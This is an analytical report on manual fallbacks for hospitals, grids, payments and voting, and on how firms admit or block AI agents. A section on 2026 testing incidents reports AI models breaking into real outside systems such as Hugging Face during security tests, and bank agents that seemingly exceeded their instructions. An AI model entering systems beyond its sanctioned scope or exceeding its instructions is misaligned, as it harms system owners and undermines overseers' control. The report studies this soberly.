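Hospitals regularly fall back on paper when maintenance, faults or attacks take down their records systems. In a study published in 2019, Larsen and colleagues compared paper records from such outages at two American hospitals with normal operations. Laboratory results took an average of 62% longer during an outage. That figure is rough because the paper records were incomplete, but staff confirmed in interviews that the delays were serious and blamed many of them on badly followed procedures.

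An earlier study by some of the same researchers searched about 80,000 patient-safety reports and found 76 linked to outages. In 46% of those, the hospital either had no outage procedure or its staff hadn't followed it. Hospitals had paper forms but often couldn't use them properly. The true failure rate is presumably lower, because people write safety reports when something goes wrong.

Long outages can kill patients. McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay, health researchers at the University of Minnesota, studied ransomware attacks on American hospitals between 2016 and 2021. About three in 100 hospitalised Medicare patients normally die in hospital, but about four in 100 died among those already there when an attack began. The researchers estimate that the attacks killed between 42 and 67 Medicare patients. This estimate covers everything an attack disrupts, including scanners and transfers between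 hospitals, as well as the switch to paper records. More patients would probably have died if hospitals hadn't had paper to fall back on.

### Restarting a grid by telephone

Utilities have published much less about how well they run by hand. FERC (2017) examined how eight American power companies would restart the grid after a blackout if they had also lost remote monitoring and control. All eight said they could do it, but more slowly.

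Field workers would drive to key substations, read the voltages and report them by phone or radio. At some companies, control-room staff known as "pinners" would mark the state of each line on a paper diagram with coloured pins. At others, staff would enter the readings in spreadsheets. Engineers would simulate the next step on separate computers, since the usual analysis tools need live data. Crews would mostly work 12-hour shifts, or up to 16 hours in an emergency.

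The companies expected that a full restart after a widespread blackout could take more than a day, even with remote control. Substation batteries typically last at least eight hours, so they could run out before a slow restart is finished. Some companies have generators at the substations they need first, but one company pointed out that fuel trucks might be stuck in garages whose doors need electricity. Most substations also lack the food, water and toilets a crew would need for a long stay.

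The study reviewed plans but did not test them by switching off a control room. It also covered only volunteers that the study team considered competent, so the average utility is probably less prepared. NATF's *Bulk Electric Systems Operations absent Energy Management System* (2017), a paper from an association of transmission companies, compares manual operation to a spare tyre. It predicts that the ability to keep running by hand will decline over time, and it distinguishes operators that must do many tasks by hand from those that must do only a few. An operator that wants to keep running by hand for the "weeks to months" in CISA's planning advice should therefore decide in advance which tasks it can drop.

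### What a crew would cost

The cost of a fallback crew depends mostly on whether its members have other work. Suppose, with invented figures, that the town with 20 connected pumping stations loses its links and wants someone to check each station once a day. A visit takes two hours including driving, and a worker with a truck costs $75 an hour, which gives the $150 per visit used earlier. Twenty visits take 40 hours, so the town needs five workers a day, or seven in all to cover weekends.

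| Arrangement | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Seven full-time workers kept in reserve | 7 × 2,000 hours × $75 | $1,050,000 a year |
| Seven workers from other departments, trained three days a year | 7 × 24 hours × $75 | $12,600 a year |
| One month of daily visits | 600 visits × $150 | $90,000 |

The 20 links save the town $4,500 per station, or $90,000 a year. No town would spend over a million dollars on a reserve crew to back them up, but training workers from parks and roads costs only 14% of the savings. FERC found power companies making similar plans to have line-maintenance and construction staff take readings at substations. One company learned from an exercise that these workers need regular refresher training.

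Borrowed workers are cheap only while the links work. A month of manual operation uses up a year's savings from the links and leaves the parks and roads without maintenance. The calculation also holds only if each station's own controller still works. If attackers have wiped the controllers and somebody has to stand at every pump, staffing 20 posts in 12-hour shifts takes 40 people a day. Few towns could keep that up for longer than the day and a half Plymouth spent restoring its connections.

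### The Securing Energy Infrastructure Act

The main American attempt to develop older technology as a defence for the grid grew out of the 2015 attack in Ukraine, where switching by hand helped restore power. *Securing Energy Infrastructure Act* (2018), the Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources' report on an early version of the bill, notes that Ukraine relied on manual technology more than most American utilities did, and that the attack could otherwise have been worse.

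That version of the bill would have had the national laboratories study ways to isolate the most critical systems, including "analog and nondigital control systems" and physical controls. *King Legislation Protecting Energy Grid from Cyberattacks Included in Finalized 2020 Defense Authorization Bill*, from the office of the bill's sponsor, Senator Angus King, describes the aim as replacing automated systems with low-tech redundancies such as manual procedures.

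The proposed measures were very limited for such a large aim. Companies would join a two-year pilot voluntarily, and the 2018 text gave federal agencies no new power to issue rules. The Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources' report on the next version, *Securing Energy Infrastructure Act* (2019), put the cost at $11.5 million. Congress passed the measure in December 2019 as part of the annual defence bill. The Department of Energy's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2020 (NDAA)* summarises the enacted duties as finding new kinds of weakness, evaluating technology that isolates control systems, and writing a national engineering strategy.

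The resulting work consisted almost entirely of documents. The Department of Energy's *Securing Energy Infrastructure Executive Task Force* lists the engineering strategy, a searchable table of more than 75 security standards, a model network design for electricity companies and 20 categories of weakness in control systems. In December 2025, six years after the law passed, the department still described the final report as "coming soon".

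These documents may influence what engineers build. Under the strategy, engineers are meant to consider cyberattacks from the start of a design, when a mechanical safeguard is cheapest to add. But the law didn't require any utility to install an analogue control or train a crew, and the department's list doesn't include a programme to do either.

### Cash and offline cards in the Nordic countries

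On 1 July 2026, Sweden protected two fallbacks for payments, one of which was cash. Food shops and pharmacies with staffed tills have had to accept cash up to a limit since then (Yttergren, *Ny kontantlag i matbutiker 1 juli 2026*, 2026). The government wanted to prepare for crises and help people who depend on cash. *Läden in Schweden müssen wieder Bargeld annehmen*, a report by the Swiss broadcaster SRF, says the change isn't a real comeback for cash. Compliance was uncertain from the start because some shopkeepers said they would keep refusing cash, according to Ålandstidningen's *Trots ny lag* (2026).

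The other fallback keeps cards working when the data link fails. *Offline payments*, a page from Sweden's central bank, the Riksbank, describes an agreement with banks and shops that lets customers buy essentials such as food, medicine and fuel with a physical card and a PIN during disruptions of up to seven days. Iceland introduced a similar arrangement on the same date, with a standard limit of 50,000 krónur per card, according to RegAlert (2026). The Riksbank also wants an offline version of Swish, Sweden's mobile payment service, according to its *Payments Report 2026* (2026).

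An offline card payment still needs a working chip, terminal and power supply, so it protects against a lost connection but not against a blackout or a faulty terminal. Cash works in more kinds of failure if people have some and shops can give change, but this becomes harder to guarantee as people use cash less. In the Riksbank's *Offline card payments should be possible no later than 1 July 2026*, the governor describes digital payment as widespread and cash use as low.

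Neither measure removes a connection. Banks can still move money by software as before, and an offline payment goes into the same accounts once the link returns. Sweden has made its shops less dependent on the network without changing the share of its payment system that software can reach.

### How American voting returned to paper

The United States went further with its elections and removed the software path. After disputes over punch cards in the 2000 election, many states bought touch-screen machines that stored votes in computer memory. Many printed no record of the vote, so nobody could check whether the stored vote matched the voter's choice. Security experts had long complained about this, and Russian attacks on election systems in 2016 made it a national concern.

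The next table combines estimates from the Brennan Center, a policy institute at New York University, with data from the non-profit Verified Voting, as reported in Declare News' *What Is Meant by the Term ‘Paper Ballots’*. The 98% figure is a forecast the Brennan Center made before the 2024 election.

| Election | Votes with a paper record | Registered voters in places with paperless machines |
|---|---|---|
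| 2016 | 82% | 22% |
| 2020 | 93% | 9% |
| 2024 | about 98% | 1.3% |

The percentages in a row don't add up to 100 because one column counts votes and the other counts registered voters. People in a paperless county could also vote on paper by post.

Later figures probably don't show a real reversal. Bipartisan Policy Center's *United in Security* (2026) puts hand-marked ballots at 69%, ballots marked with the help of a machine at 27%, and paperless systems at 4%. But Sherman (2026) found that only Louisiana still had machines without a paper trail, while Votebeat (2025) also counted a handful of counties in four other states. Louisiana and a few Texas counties made up 1.3% of registered voters in 2024, so the 4% seems to include touch-screen machines that print a record.

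Machines still make the initial count of paper ballots because they are faster and more accurate than people. Officials in most states then check the result, often by counting a sample of ballots by hand. In 2020 Georgia counted every presidential ballot by hand, which would have been impossible two years earlier. The switch to paper quickly reduced the share of votes recorded only in software, but it probably changed the reachable share in the strict sense very little, since voting machines generally have no internet connection.

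### Whether grids and waterworks could do the same

The share of registered voters in places with paperless machines fell by about 29% a year between 2016 and 2024. If officials had replaced machines only as they wore out, at a tenth of them each year, about 10% of voters would still have lived in such places in 2024. But many of the machines dated from the early 2000s, so they were due for replacement at about the same time.

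Money sped this up. Brennan Center and Verified Voting's *Costs for Replacing Voting Equipment in 2024* counts $380 million in federal grants in 2018 and $425 million in 2020. The total, $805 million, is 70 times the estimated cost of the Securing Energy Infrastructure Act. States also set deadlines, with Indiana, Mississippi and Tennessee requiring paper records by 2024 and Texas giving its counties until 2026. Split among America's nearly 49,500 community water systems, the $805 million would come to about $16,000 each, roughly the hypothetical cost of connecting a single pumping station.

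The attacks of July 2026 were for water what 2016 was for elections, and controllers wear out about as fast as voting machines. Congress could supply the money and the deadlines. The running costs would be harder to overcome. Elections take place on a few days a year with temporary staff already on hand, and scanning paper ballots is almost as convenient as electronic voting. A pump runs all year, and without its remote link someone has to keep driving out to it. Roughly 70% of voters also lived in places that used hand-marked paper ballots in 2016, so most election offices already knew how to run an election that way. Even with these advantages, Louisiana has struggled for years to replace its voting machines.

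Utilities could more easily copy a narrower part of the idea by keeping the software for daily work and putting one safeguard beyond its reach. A paper ballot is a record that a faulty machine can't alter afterwards. At a pumping station, the equivalent might be a separately wired float switch that starts the pump when the well is nearly full, whatever the controller commands. The town would keep its remote monitoring and its savings. Its software-reachable share would still be 50% of stations, but an intruder could no longer flood a basement just by commanding the pump to stay off.

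## AI agents: new interfaces and resistance to them

A town with networked pumps has to decide whether to let AI agents log in alongside staff. Giving an agent an account increases the number of programs with access but doesn't change the software-reachable share. In 2026 many organisations opened their systems to agents, and many others began refusing them.

### One request through the Model Context Protocol

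Programs have long used each other's services through application programming interfaces (APIs). A programmer reads the documentation for an API, writes code for it, and often has to rewrite that code when the API changes. An agent interface includes a description of itself that an AI model can read, so the model can work out how to use the service while doing a task. The best-known standard for such interfaces is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which the AI company Anthropic released in November 2024.

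Suppose the town with 40 pumping stations puts an MCP server, a program that offers services to agents, in front of its monitoring database. A maintenance manager asks an agent whether the pump at station 12 has run longer than usual this week.

The agent's application requests the server's list of tools, which gives each tool's name, a description in ordinary language and the inputs it needs. One tool reports a pump's running hours, and another changes the level at which a pump stops. The model compares the descriptions with the manager's question, selects the running-hours tool, and fills in the station number and dates.

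The server also has to check what this agent is allowed to do. Usually, the manager logs in on the town's own page and the town issues a token, a temporary pass that might let the agent read data but not send commands. The agent never handles the manager's password. The application then sends the call, and the server checks the token, looks up the hours and returns them. The model uses the result to answer the manager, or makes another call if it needs last month's hours to compare.

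The protocol makes authorisation optional, so a careless owner can put a server online that accepts commands from anyone. The model also chooses tools using descriptions written by the server's owner, and a misleading description can make it choose the wrong one.

A shared protocol is attractive because it lets one interface work with many agents. Connecting 10 agent applications to 50 systems individually would take 500 pieces of custom code. With a shared protocol, it takes 60, one for each application and each system.

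Digital Applied's *MCP Adoption Statistics 2026* (2026), a consultancy's compilation, reports more than 10,000 active public MCP servers and more than 97 million monthly downloads of the protocol's development kits. The downloads greatly overstate the number of users, because automated systems often download the same package each time they rebuild a program. In a more useful survey by the software company Stacklok, 41% of software organisations had MCP servers in limited or broad production. Digital Applied withdrew an earlier figure of 78% because it had no reliable source. The 41% describes software companies, which adopt such technology much earlier than waterworks do.

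Payment companies are building similar interfaces for purchases. Google launched its Agent Payments Protocol in September 2025 with more than 60 partner organisations. The customer digitally signs an instruction stating what the agent may buy, and the shop and card company can check the signature before taking the money. The number of partners shows commercial interest, but it is weak evidence of how many payments agents make.

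Consumer agents have spread quickly. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said on 21 October that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts in a month and a half for Muse, the company's personal agent, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026). On 2 December, OpenAI opened its own agents, called Dots, to subscribers paying $20 a month, according to a December report in Fortune. People can easily set up an account and forget about it, so account numbers are weaker evidence of adoption than regular use.

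### Agents that use ordinary screens

An agent doesn't need a special interface if it can use the one built for people. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), a law firm's note on a case discussed below, describes how the shopping assistant in Perplexity's Comet browser works. The assistant takes screenshots of the web page on the user's computer and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for navigating the site. The user's computer then carries them out.

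Agents still make mistakes when they use websites. *How AI Agents Use Websites, Where They Fail, and What to Fix* (Zecchini, 2026) describes tests that the web consultancy Merj began in November 2025. An agent that failed a task in December might complete it by the following September, while a new model could fail at something else. Zecchini also argues that sites built to work with aids for disabled users are easier for agents to use, since agents and these aids both depend on clear labels and standard page structure.

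Existing websites therefore come within agents' reach even when their owners do nothing. The same applies to industrial control screens that run in a browser or over remote desktop software. An agent with a staff member's login and a view of the screen could try to operate a utility's 15-year-old control system, even if the manufacturer never built an agent interface.

AI agents have also phoned banks, according to Tom's Hardware's *US banks scramble to restrict AI agent activity*. A clerk still has to act on such a call, but software can now start a process that once needed a human caller, and the bank needs no new equipment.

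### Advice and action in critical sectors

An agent that changes a pump setting may use the same model and data as one that only recommends the change, but its mistakes can flood a street rather than waste five minutes of a worker's time.

Many industrial AI products still leave it to a person to act. Siemens' Industrial Copilot, for example, drafts controller programs that an engineer can check before loading. But AI was already controlling some equipment automatically before today's agents. In 2022 the Japanese companies Yokogawa and JSR reported that an AI system had run part of a chemical plant for 35 days. That system was a specialised controller for one process, whereas an agent can move between different tools and tasks.

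In *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI. Why visibility must come first*, Lee (2026) argues that industry is moving AI from supporting roles into the control loop, the repeated cycle of measuring a process and adjusting it. Some early adopters are exploring agents for mining and for battery, solar and wind farms. Lee runs Dragos, which sells security monitoring for industrial networks. The article doesn't include a count of sites that have gone beyond exploring, so it is evidence that the move has started but not that it is common.

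Lee also warns that an AI supplier could fail in a market downturn and its product could disappear overnight. A plant that relied on it would need staff who could still run the process manually or with the older system.

Official guidance favours using AI to advise operators rather than to control equipment. In December 2025, CISA and the Australian Cyber Security Centre, with agencies from several other countries, published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. The guide tells operators to keep people responsible for safety decisions and warns against leaving these to large language models, the technology behind most agents. It also favours designs that send data out of the control network to the AI, so that the AI doesn't need permanent access to the network. With a data diode, which passes data in only one direction, an agent outside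 the plant could advise staff but couldn't send commands to the equipment.

On 1 December, Korea's Financial Services Commission announced a test programme, to be introduced in stages, in which AI agents would carry out financial transactions for consumers. It also plans common rules for an agent's identity, the authority a customer has delegated to it, checks on the terms of a transaction, and records of what the agent did. Existing financial law reportedly assumes that a person is acting, so the regulator also wants to settle who is liable when an agent causes a loss. These plans accompany the loosening of the country's network separation rule.

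An American medical pilot has already reached the stage of action. On 5 October, Utah began allowing an AI system from the company Nolla Health to issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. Becker's Hospital Review's *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026) describes how supervision loosens:

| Patients | What the physician does |
|---|---|
| First 100 | Approves every prescription before it takes effect |
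| Up to the 500th | Reviews decisions afterwards |
| After that | Checks a weekly sample |

After the hundredth patient, nobody has to approve the system's prescriptions in advance. A later review can improve the system, but by then a patient may have used the wrong cream. The system can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin, which limits the harm. Utah had already let another company's AI renew nearly 200 common medications for chronic conditions.

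Electronic prescribing was software-reachable before either pilot. Utah changed who may make the decision, and the reachable share of American healthcare is the same as in September.

### Whether an agent makes a connection worthwhile

Agents could raise *r*, the rate at which owners connect existing equipment, if they make the data from a link more valuable. The pumping-station example can show how large this effect might be. **The figures are again invented.**

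Suppose a read-only agent costs the town $300 a year per station and spots faults early enough to avoid two $400 emergency call-outs, for a net gain of $500 a year. Without the agent, connecting a new station was worthwhile if the expected losses from the link stayed below $3,000 a year. With it, the limit rises to $3,500. The agent changes the decision only at stations where the expected loss falls between those two figures, so *r* rises slightly.

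Letting the agent command the pumps might avoid another two call-outs, worth $800 a year. But if it makes one $60,000 mistake per station every 50 years, the average loss is $1,200 a year, and the town should only let it read data. Letting it command the pumps saves money only if such mistakes happen less than once in 75 years per station. Even at that rate, 40 stations would together have a $60,000 mistake about every two years, which a council would find hard to defend even though the savings would equal the losses.

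The calculation also treats mistakes as independent, but one agent that misreads a storm could make the same mistake at every station on the same night. A town could reduce this risk by letting the agent change only a few stations at a time and fitting each station with a separately wired float switch. These precautions would cost money, but less than giving up the agent's help.

### What the count of exposed AI tools includes

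In mid-2026, Censys found more than 294,000 internet addresses exposing at least one of 43 AI tools, up about 60% from about 183,000 in October 2025. Its count of exposed industrial hosts rose only about 4% in roughly two years, so people are putting AI software online much faster than industrial controllers.

The tools in the count do very different things. Langflow, which people use to build AI workflows and agents, grew 169%. LiteLLM, which grew 97%, passes requests from one program to several AI models and stores the access keys for all of them, so anyone who breaks into it can steal them all. Ollama, which is also often found on exposed servers, lets people run language models on their own computers. An exposed Ollama server may answer a stranger's questions at its owner's expense, but it isn't an agent and needn't be connected to anything else.

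Counts of exposed servers are hard to interpret because the trend can depend on the starting month. *Ollama in the Wild* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) reports a year of daily internet scans, in which the number of exposed Ollama servers rose 53.3%, from 10,473 in February 2025 to 16,059 in February 2026. But the number had already peaked at 16,821 in April 2025, and it fell about 5% from then to February 2026.

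Most of the servers were also temporary. Xu and colleagues found 152,137 different addresses over the year, more than nine times the number online on the last day, and 26.4% of them appeared on only one day. The servers ran mostly on the networks of cloud and hosting companies, whereas most exposed industrial devices use consumer and mobile connections. The growth is good evidence of careless AI deployment, but it isn't evidence that AI tools have been connected to pumps or breakers.

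### Amazon against Perplexity and Muse

Amazon has made the best-documented attempt to keep agents out. In November 2025, it accused Perplexity of computer fraud because the assistant in Perplexity's Comet browser was shopping in customers' password-protected Amazon accounts. Amazon later alleged in court that the assistant didn't identify itself as an AI agent and broke Amazon's terms of service. Perplexity replied that it had its users' permission.

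On 9 March 2026, a federal district court in California granted Amazon a preliminary injunction that barred the assistant from Amazon's site while the case continued. The judge reasoned that the assistant needed Amazon's permission as well as its customers'. The Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals cancelled the injunction on 4 August.

The central question in the appeal was what it means to "access" a computer under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American anti-hacking law. According to Cooley, the judges found that the user accessed Amazon's computers using a tool, since Perplexity's servers never communicated directly with Amazon's. They also found Amazon's evidence of harm weak. EFF, a digital-rights group that filed a brief in the case, welcomed the decision as legally and technically correct.

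The decision does not establish a general right to use agents. It might not cover an agent that runs in its developer's data centre and contacts a website from there, or one that acts with more autonomy. It also left Amazon free to sue over breach of contract. The judges were assessing who was likely to win on the evidence so far, so the case continues.

Amazon asked the appeals court to reconsider and lost on 10 September. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) quotes the August opinion, in which the court warned that an injunction would "impair consumer choice". On 21 September, Amazon filed an amended complaint that relied on contract law and accused Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, reports Amazon's claim that Perplexity's own servers contradicted what it had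 told the judges. The claim could matter a great deal if it concerns how Comet's traffic reaches Amazon, because the August ruling depended on that point.

On the evening of 20 September, Amazon began blocking another agent, Meta's Muse, without waiting for the courts. Meta had declined a request to remove Amazon from the service. Customers saw a message that "continued access by an unauthorized AI agent" violated Amazon's terms. Amazon told reporters that Muse didn't identify itself and seemed to capture and store customers' login details. Meta had said at the launch that Muse could use stored passwords without seeing them.

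Websites have long used a file called robots.txt to ask named programs to stay away from some or all pages. Amazon could not use this method against Muse because, as Manic (2026) points out in *Amazon Blocked Meta's Muse, And Robots.txt Had Nothing To Say*, Muse gave no separate name to list in the file. Amazon instead used its terms of service, which customers had accepted.

Infrastructure operators are in a stronger position than Amazon to keep agents out. A shopper owns their account and can let an agent use it against Amazon's wishes, but a waterworks issues every account on its control system and can refuse to issue one to an agent. An agent could still get in if an outside technician used one during an approved maintenance session. The technician's login would be valid, so the utility's gateway might not reveal that an agent was choosing the commands. A contract could forbid this, but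 the utility would still need a way to detect it.

### Banks, employers and insurers

Banks have a particularly strong reason to worry about agents that use customers' logins. JPMorgan Chase's finance chief, Jeremy Barnum, described agents that move money by using shared login details and reading the screen, according to InternetUA, a Ukrainian news site summarising an Engadget article. Barnum called these methods unsafe and said the bank was trying to block them. He added that customers who hand over their details could be liable for what the agent does.

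Morgan Stanley, Bank of America and Wells Fargo are also blocking agents and changing their terms, according to an Axios report that Tom's Hardware summarises. Axios also reported that banks had detected agents in customers' accounts, and that some of the agents seemed to have exceeded their instructions. Reuters couldn't immediately verify the detections, according to EconoTimes' *JPMorgan Blocks Some Credential-Sharing Services That Let AI Agents Move Money* (2026). A bank that can't reliably distinguish agents from customers will also struggle to count how often agents misbehave.

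Employers and insurers can restrict agents without any change to websites. In December 2025, the consultancy Gartner advised companies to block AI browsers, such as Comet, on work computers for now. Verisk, which drafts standard policies for American insurers, introduced optional general liability exclusions from January 2026 for harm from generative AI, whether or not an agent is involved. A utility with such an exclusion in its policy might let an agent read data but not issue commands, because the utility itself would have to pay for any harm from a wrong command.

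Public hostility to AI is a poor guide to whether people will accept agents. People can oppose a data centre because of its effect on electricity bills and still let an agent order their groceries. Others may like chatbots but refuse to give one their bank password. A useful poll would ask about particular permissions, such as reading a balance, paying a bill or changing a prescription, rather than about trust in AI generally. It would also distinguish a customer's own agent from one used by the bank or hospital.

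### How much blocking there is

Most evidence that websites block AI agents consists of examples from well-known companies. Slashdot's *Websites Are Closing Their Doors to AI Agents* (2026), which quotes a report by The Verge, covers many of them. It also mentions users who found that agents no longer worked on Cars.com and Amtrak's site, though users can't always tell why an agent fails.

| Company | Position in autumn 2026 |
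|---|---|
| Amazon | Blocks Muse |
| JPMorgan Chase, Charles Schwab | Block agents from customers' accounts over security |
| eBay | Forbids unauthorised agents that buy for users |
| Yelp | Admits agents that pay for its data |
| Delta Air Lines | Offers no booking link for outside agents |
| Walmart, Gap, Sephora, Best Buy | Let Muse shop under partnerships with Meta |
| Shopify | Has opened its network of shops to agents |

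Some apparent refusals are accidents. Meta's Muse ran into checks on Walmart's site even though the two companies are partners, and Walmart said it hadn't designed those checks to stop Muse. The Verge wrote that Delta was preventing agents from booking, but InternetUA reports that the airline didn't confirm any deliberate block. *Why some websites are blocking AI agents from accessing the web* (Parvez, 2026) distinguishes deliberate bans from security systems that mistake an agent for a program copying the site's contents.

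*Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* (Zhao and Berman, 2025) found that many news publishers used robots.txt to block programs that collect articles for AI companies. A shopping agent, by contrast, visits a site because a customer has asked it to. A publisher might well block the article-collecting programs but allow a paying reader's agent, so robots.txt figures can't show how many websites refuse agents.

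The table shows that refusal is widespread among prominent companies, but not what share of the web is closed to agents. To estimate that share, researchers would need to give a person and several agents the same tasks on a random sample of websites, then find out why each failure happened. The agent might have misunderstood the page, triggered an ordinary security check or met a deliberate ban. The researchers would have to repeat the test every few months because agents and websites both change quickly.

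### The testing incidents of 2026

Between July and September 2026, several AI laboratories disclosed that their models had entered real outside systems during security tests. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) described four cases in which Claude models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. CNN and The Indian Express reported that Meta and Google had confirmed incidents involving their own models.

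Specialists who knew that isolation mattered set up these tests, yet some of the environments were connected anyway. This is another reason to doubt reports from ordinary waterworks that their systems are air-gapped.

Companies tightened access that autumn, but the timing is weak evidence that the incidents caused it. Amazon complained about hidden agents and stored passwords, and JPMorgan complained about shared logins. Both problems can occur without an agent escaping from a test. The incidents may have made executives more cautious in general, but showing this would take internal records or a comparison with companies that decided on their restrictions before July.

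The main political proposals deal with AI models and the companies that build them. On 30 November, Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for an international agreement that humans must always keep control of AI. According to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), the proposed "Manchester Compact" would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. An oversight rule could require a person to approve some of an agent's commands, but nothing in the outline would disconnect a pump from a network.

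The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, goes much further. It would outlaw AI that far exceeds human abilities, along with systems that have certain warning traits, and pause the development of advanced AI. A November article in Reason argued that the bill would criminalise some of today's AI. If so, it could remove many agents from service, but people and ordinary programs could still operate the same equipment. The bill has not become law.

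### Approved agents and refused agents

Much of the resistance seems to consist of companies approving some agents and refusing others. Amazon blocks Muse but runs its own agent, Buy for Me, which buys goods from other retailers. PYMNTS's *Amazon Tightens Platform Access as AI Shopping Agents Expand* reports that Amazon has also signalled willingness to work with outside agents in future. Yelp requires payment, and Walmart has partnered with Meta. These companies object much more to agents they can't identify, charge or control than to automated shopping itself.

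New technical standards would make sorting easier. 24matins' *Les protections anti-bot deviennent le nouveau mur des agents IA* (2026) reports that Meta and others are working on a common way for authorised agents to deal with websites. The internet company Cloudflare is tackling a narrower problem. A website may be able to identify a popular agent but not the person using it, so if one of the agent's 100,000 users commits fraud, the site has to block all of them or none. Rijo's *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues* (2026) describes an identifier that lets a site act against one account behind a shared agent. A new coalition, whose members haven't been named, is taking the question of agent identity to the IETF, which writes many internet standards.

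Some of the resistance reduces access, at least for now. If a bank refuses every agent that uses a shared login and offers no other route, its customers have no automated way to move money. TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) reports that Amazon plans to block Google's and OpenAI's agents too, which would leave Amazon shoppers with few outside agents to choose from. Requiring formal approval could also leave a few large companies' agents in control of most of the traffic, because a small developer may not be able to afford Yelp's fee or negotiate with Walmart.

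Banking will be the clearest test of whether resistance to agents lasts. If American banks still offer agents no approved way to make payments by the early 2030s, resistance will have kept them out. If the banks adopt identity and permission rules like those Korea is planning, today's blocks will look like a temporary measure while the industry built something safer. The second outcome seems more likely, because customers want the service and Barnum's objection was to how agents get in. Either way, customers will still be able to move money online, so the share of banking that software can reach will hardly change.

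Power and water companies will probably screen agents even more strictly, because they control every account. Many would choose the agent supplied with their control system, since they lack the staff to assess alternatives. This would keep thousands of unknown programs away from their equipment, but it could put one supplier's agent in hundreds of utilities. A faulty update or a stolen supplier account could then affect all of them at once, including those that had refused every other agent.

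## Past and present forecasts of disconnection

Security experts have warned for more than a decade that societies are connecting too much. The Americans Richard Danzig (in 2014), Bruce Schneier (from 2016) and Dan Geer (in 2018) made influential versions of this argument. Only Schneier predicted that connection would peak. Danzig recommended giving up some connection, and Geer expected it to keep growing unless governments stepped in.

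### Danzig's strategy of abnegation

Danzig (2014), a former Navy secretary, argued in *Surviving on a Diet of Poisoned Fruit* that the features that make digital systems useful also make them unsafe. A network that gives colleagues access can also admit intruders, and complex software has more places for flaws to hide. Defences help but are never complete, and users buy less security than they could because it costs money and is inconvenient. Attackers also adapt faster than protection spreads. In the summary, reproduced in Just Security's *New Cybersecurity Primer by the Center for a New American Security*, Danzig concludes that the government should deliberately give up some digital benefits in the systems that national security depends on.

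Danzig called this a strategy of abnegation. According to the definition quoted by ExecutiveGov, critical systems should have digital capabilities "no more extensive than required to perform their core mission". At a pumping station, that might mean a controller that can start and stop the pumps but can't accept a new program over the network.

Danzig also wanted systems to include people and non-digital parts, and gave two examples in an interview with Walsh (2015, in *Danzig*). A power company could run on digital controls but keep some safety systems analogue, so that an intruder couldn't both control the equipment and falsify what the operators see. A computer that issues passwords automatically could hand over to a person when requests reach ten times the normal number.

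These are recommendations, and Danzig didn't expect a retreat from technology. Langner Group's *Follow-up surviving on a diet of poisoned fruit* (2014) quotes his view that the United States "will make its peace with the new technologies". He told Walsh that power companies were already abandoning analogue equipment because digital systems were more efficient.

Engineers at Idaho National Laboratory later developed similar ideas. IoT World Today's *Giving Low-Tech, Industrial-Grade Cyber Defense Its Due* describes one of their examples, an analogue vibration sensor that triggers a protective mechanism if someone commands a machine to destroy itself. The machine stays connected, but software can no longer wreck it that way.

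### Schneier's high-water mark

Schneier, a security technologist, made the clearest forecast of a peak in January 2017, in Schneier on Security's *Click Here to Kill Everyone*. The argument has four main premises:

1. Attackers have the advantage, because they need only one flaw while defenders have to protect a whole complex system.
2. Connected machines can injure and kill people as well as lose data.
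3. The market won't fix this, because neither the buyer nor the seller of an insecure device pays for the harm it does to others.
4. Governments regulate dangerous things, and a fatal disaster will push them to act.

Schneier guessed that society would "soon reach a high-water mark of computerization and connectivity" and then decide deliberately what to connect. He expected government policy, not the market, to drive the change.

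He had made the same prediction, without a date, in a conference talk, apparently in 2016, covered in Schneier on Security's *Rise of the Machines*. In an October 2018 interview for Pacific Standard's *How to Keep the Internet of Things From Killing Us All* (2018), he said "at some point" instead of "soon". He used nuclear power as his precedent. It looked like the future in the 1970s but became one energy source among many after accidents such as the 1979 partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania.

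Schneier also explained that the peak hadn't come yet because manufacturers were using cheap general-purpose chips that came with networking software, so connecting a refrigerator cost almost nothing extra. *For Safety's Sake, We Must Slow Innovation in Internet-Connected Things* (Schneier on Security, 2018) reports that the research firm Gartner expected over 11 billion connected devices in 2018, not counting phones and computers, almost double the number a couple of years earlier.

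### Geer's case for keeping old mechanisms

Geer's *A Rubicon* (2018) starts from the claim that risk comes from dependence. If a hospital depends on a power company that depends on a software supplier, the hospital shares the supplier's risks, perhaps without knowing it. Nobody can add up these indirect links, so people underestimate them and protect them too little. Better security adds to the problem, because long periods without a failure encourage people to depend on the system more.

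Spare equipment helps when a part wears out, such as a pump bearing, but an attacker who can disable one controller can disable a second of the same model in the same way. Protection against attack requires a backup that works by a different mechanism, and manual mechanisms seldom fail for the same reason as software. Many of them still exist and were paid for long ago. Geer thinks rebuilding them once they are gone would cost more than a country could raise.

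He concludes that national security requires an analogue option that people can still use and regularly do use. He also wants it for personal freedom, so that people who avoid digital services aren't shut out of ordinary life. One of his examples is cash, which at the time only Massachusetts required shops to accept.

Geer didn't expect any of this to happen by itself. "We will never have a more analog world than we have now," he wrote, which is close to the opposite of Schneier's forecast.

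### How the predictions have fared

Schneier made a more precise prediction in *Trusted and Trustworthy AI* (Schneier on Security, December 2023). He wrote that in 2024 people would start connecting large language models and other AI systems to sensors and to actuators, which let a computer move things.

| Prediction | Can it be scored? | Evidence by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Schneier, 2017: connectivity will soon peak | Loosely, since it has no date or measure | Wrong for American electricity meters, whose smart share rose from 56.4% in 2018 to 76.8% in 2023 |
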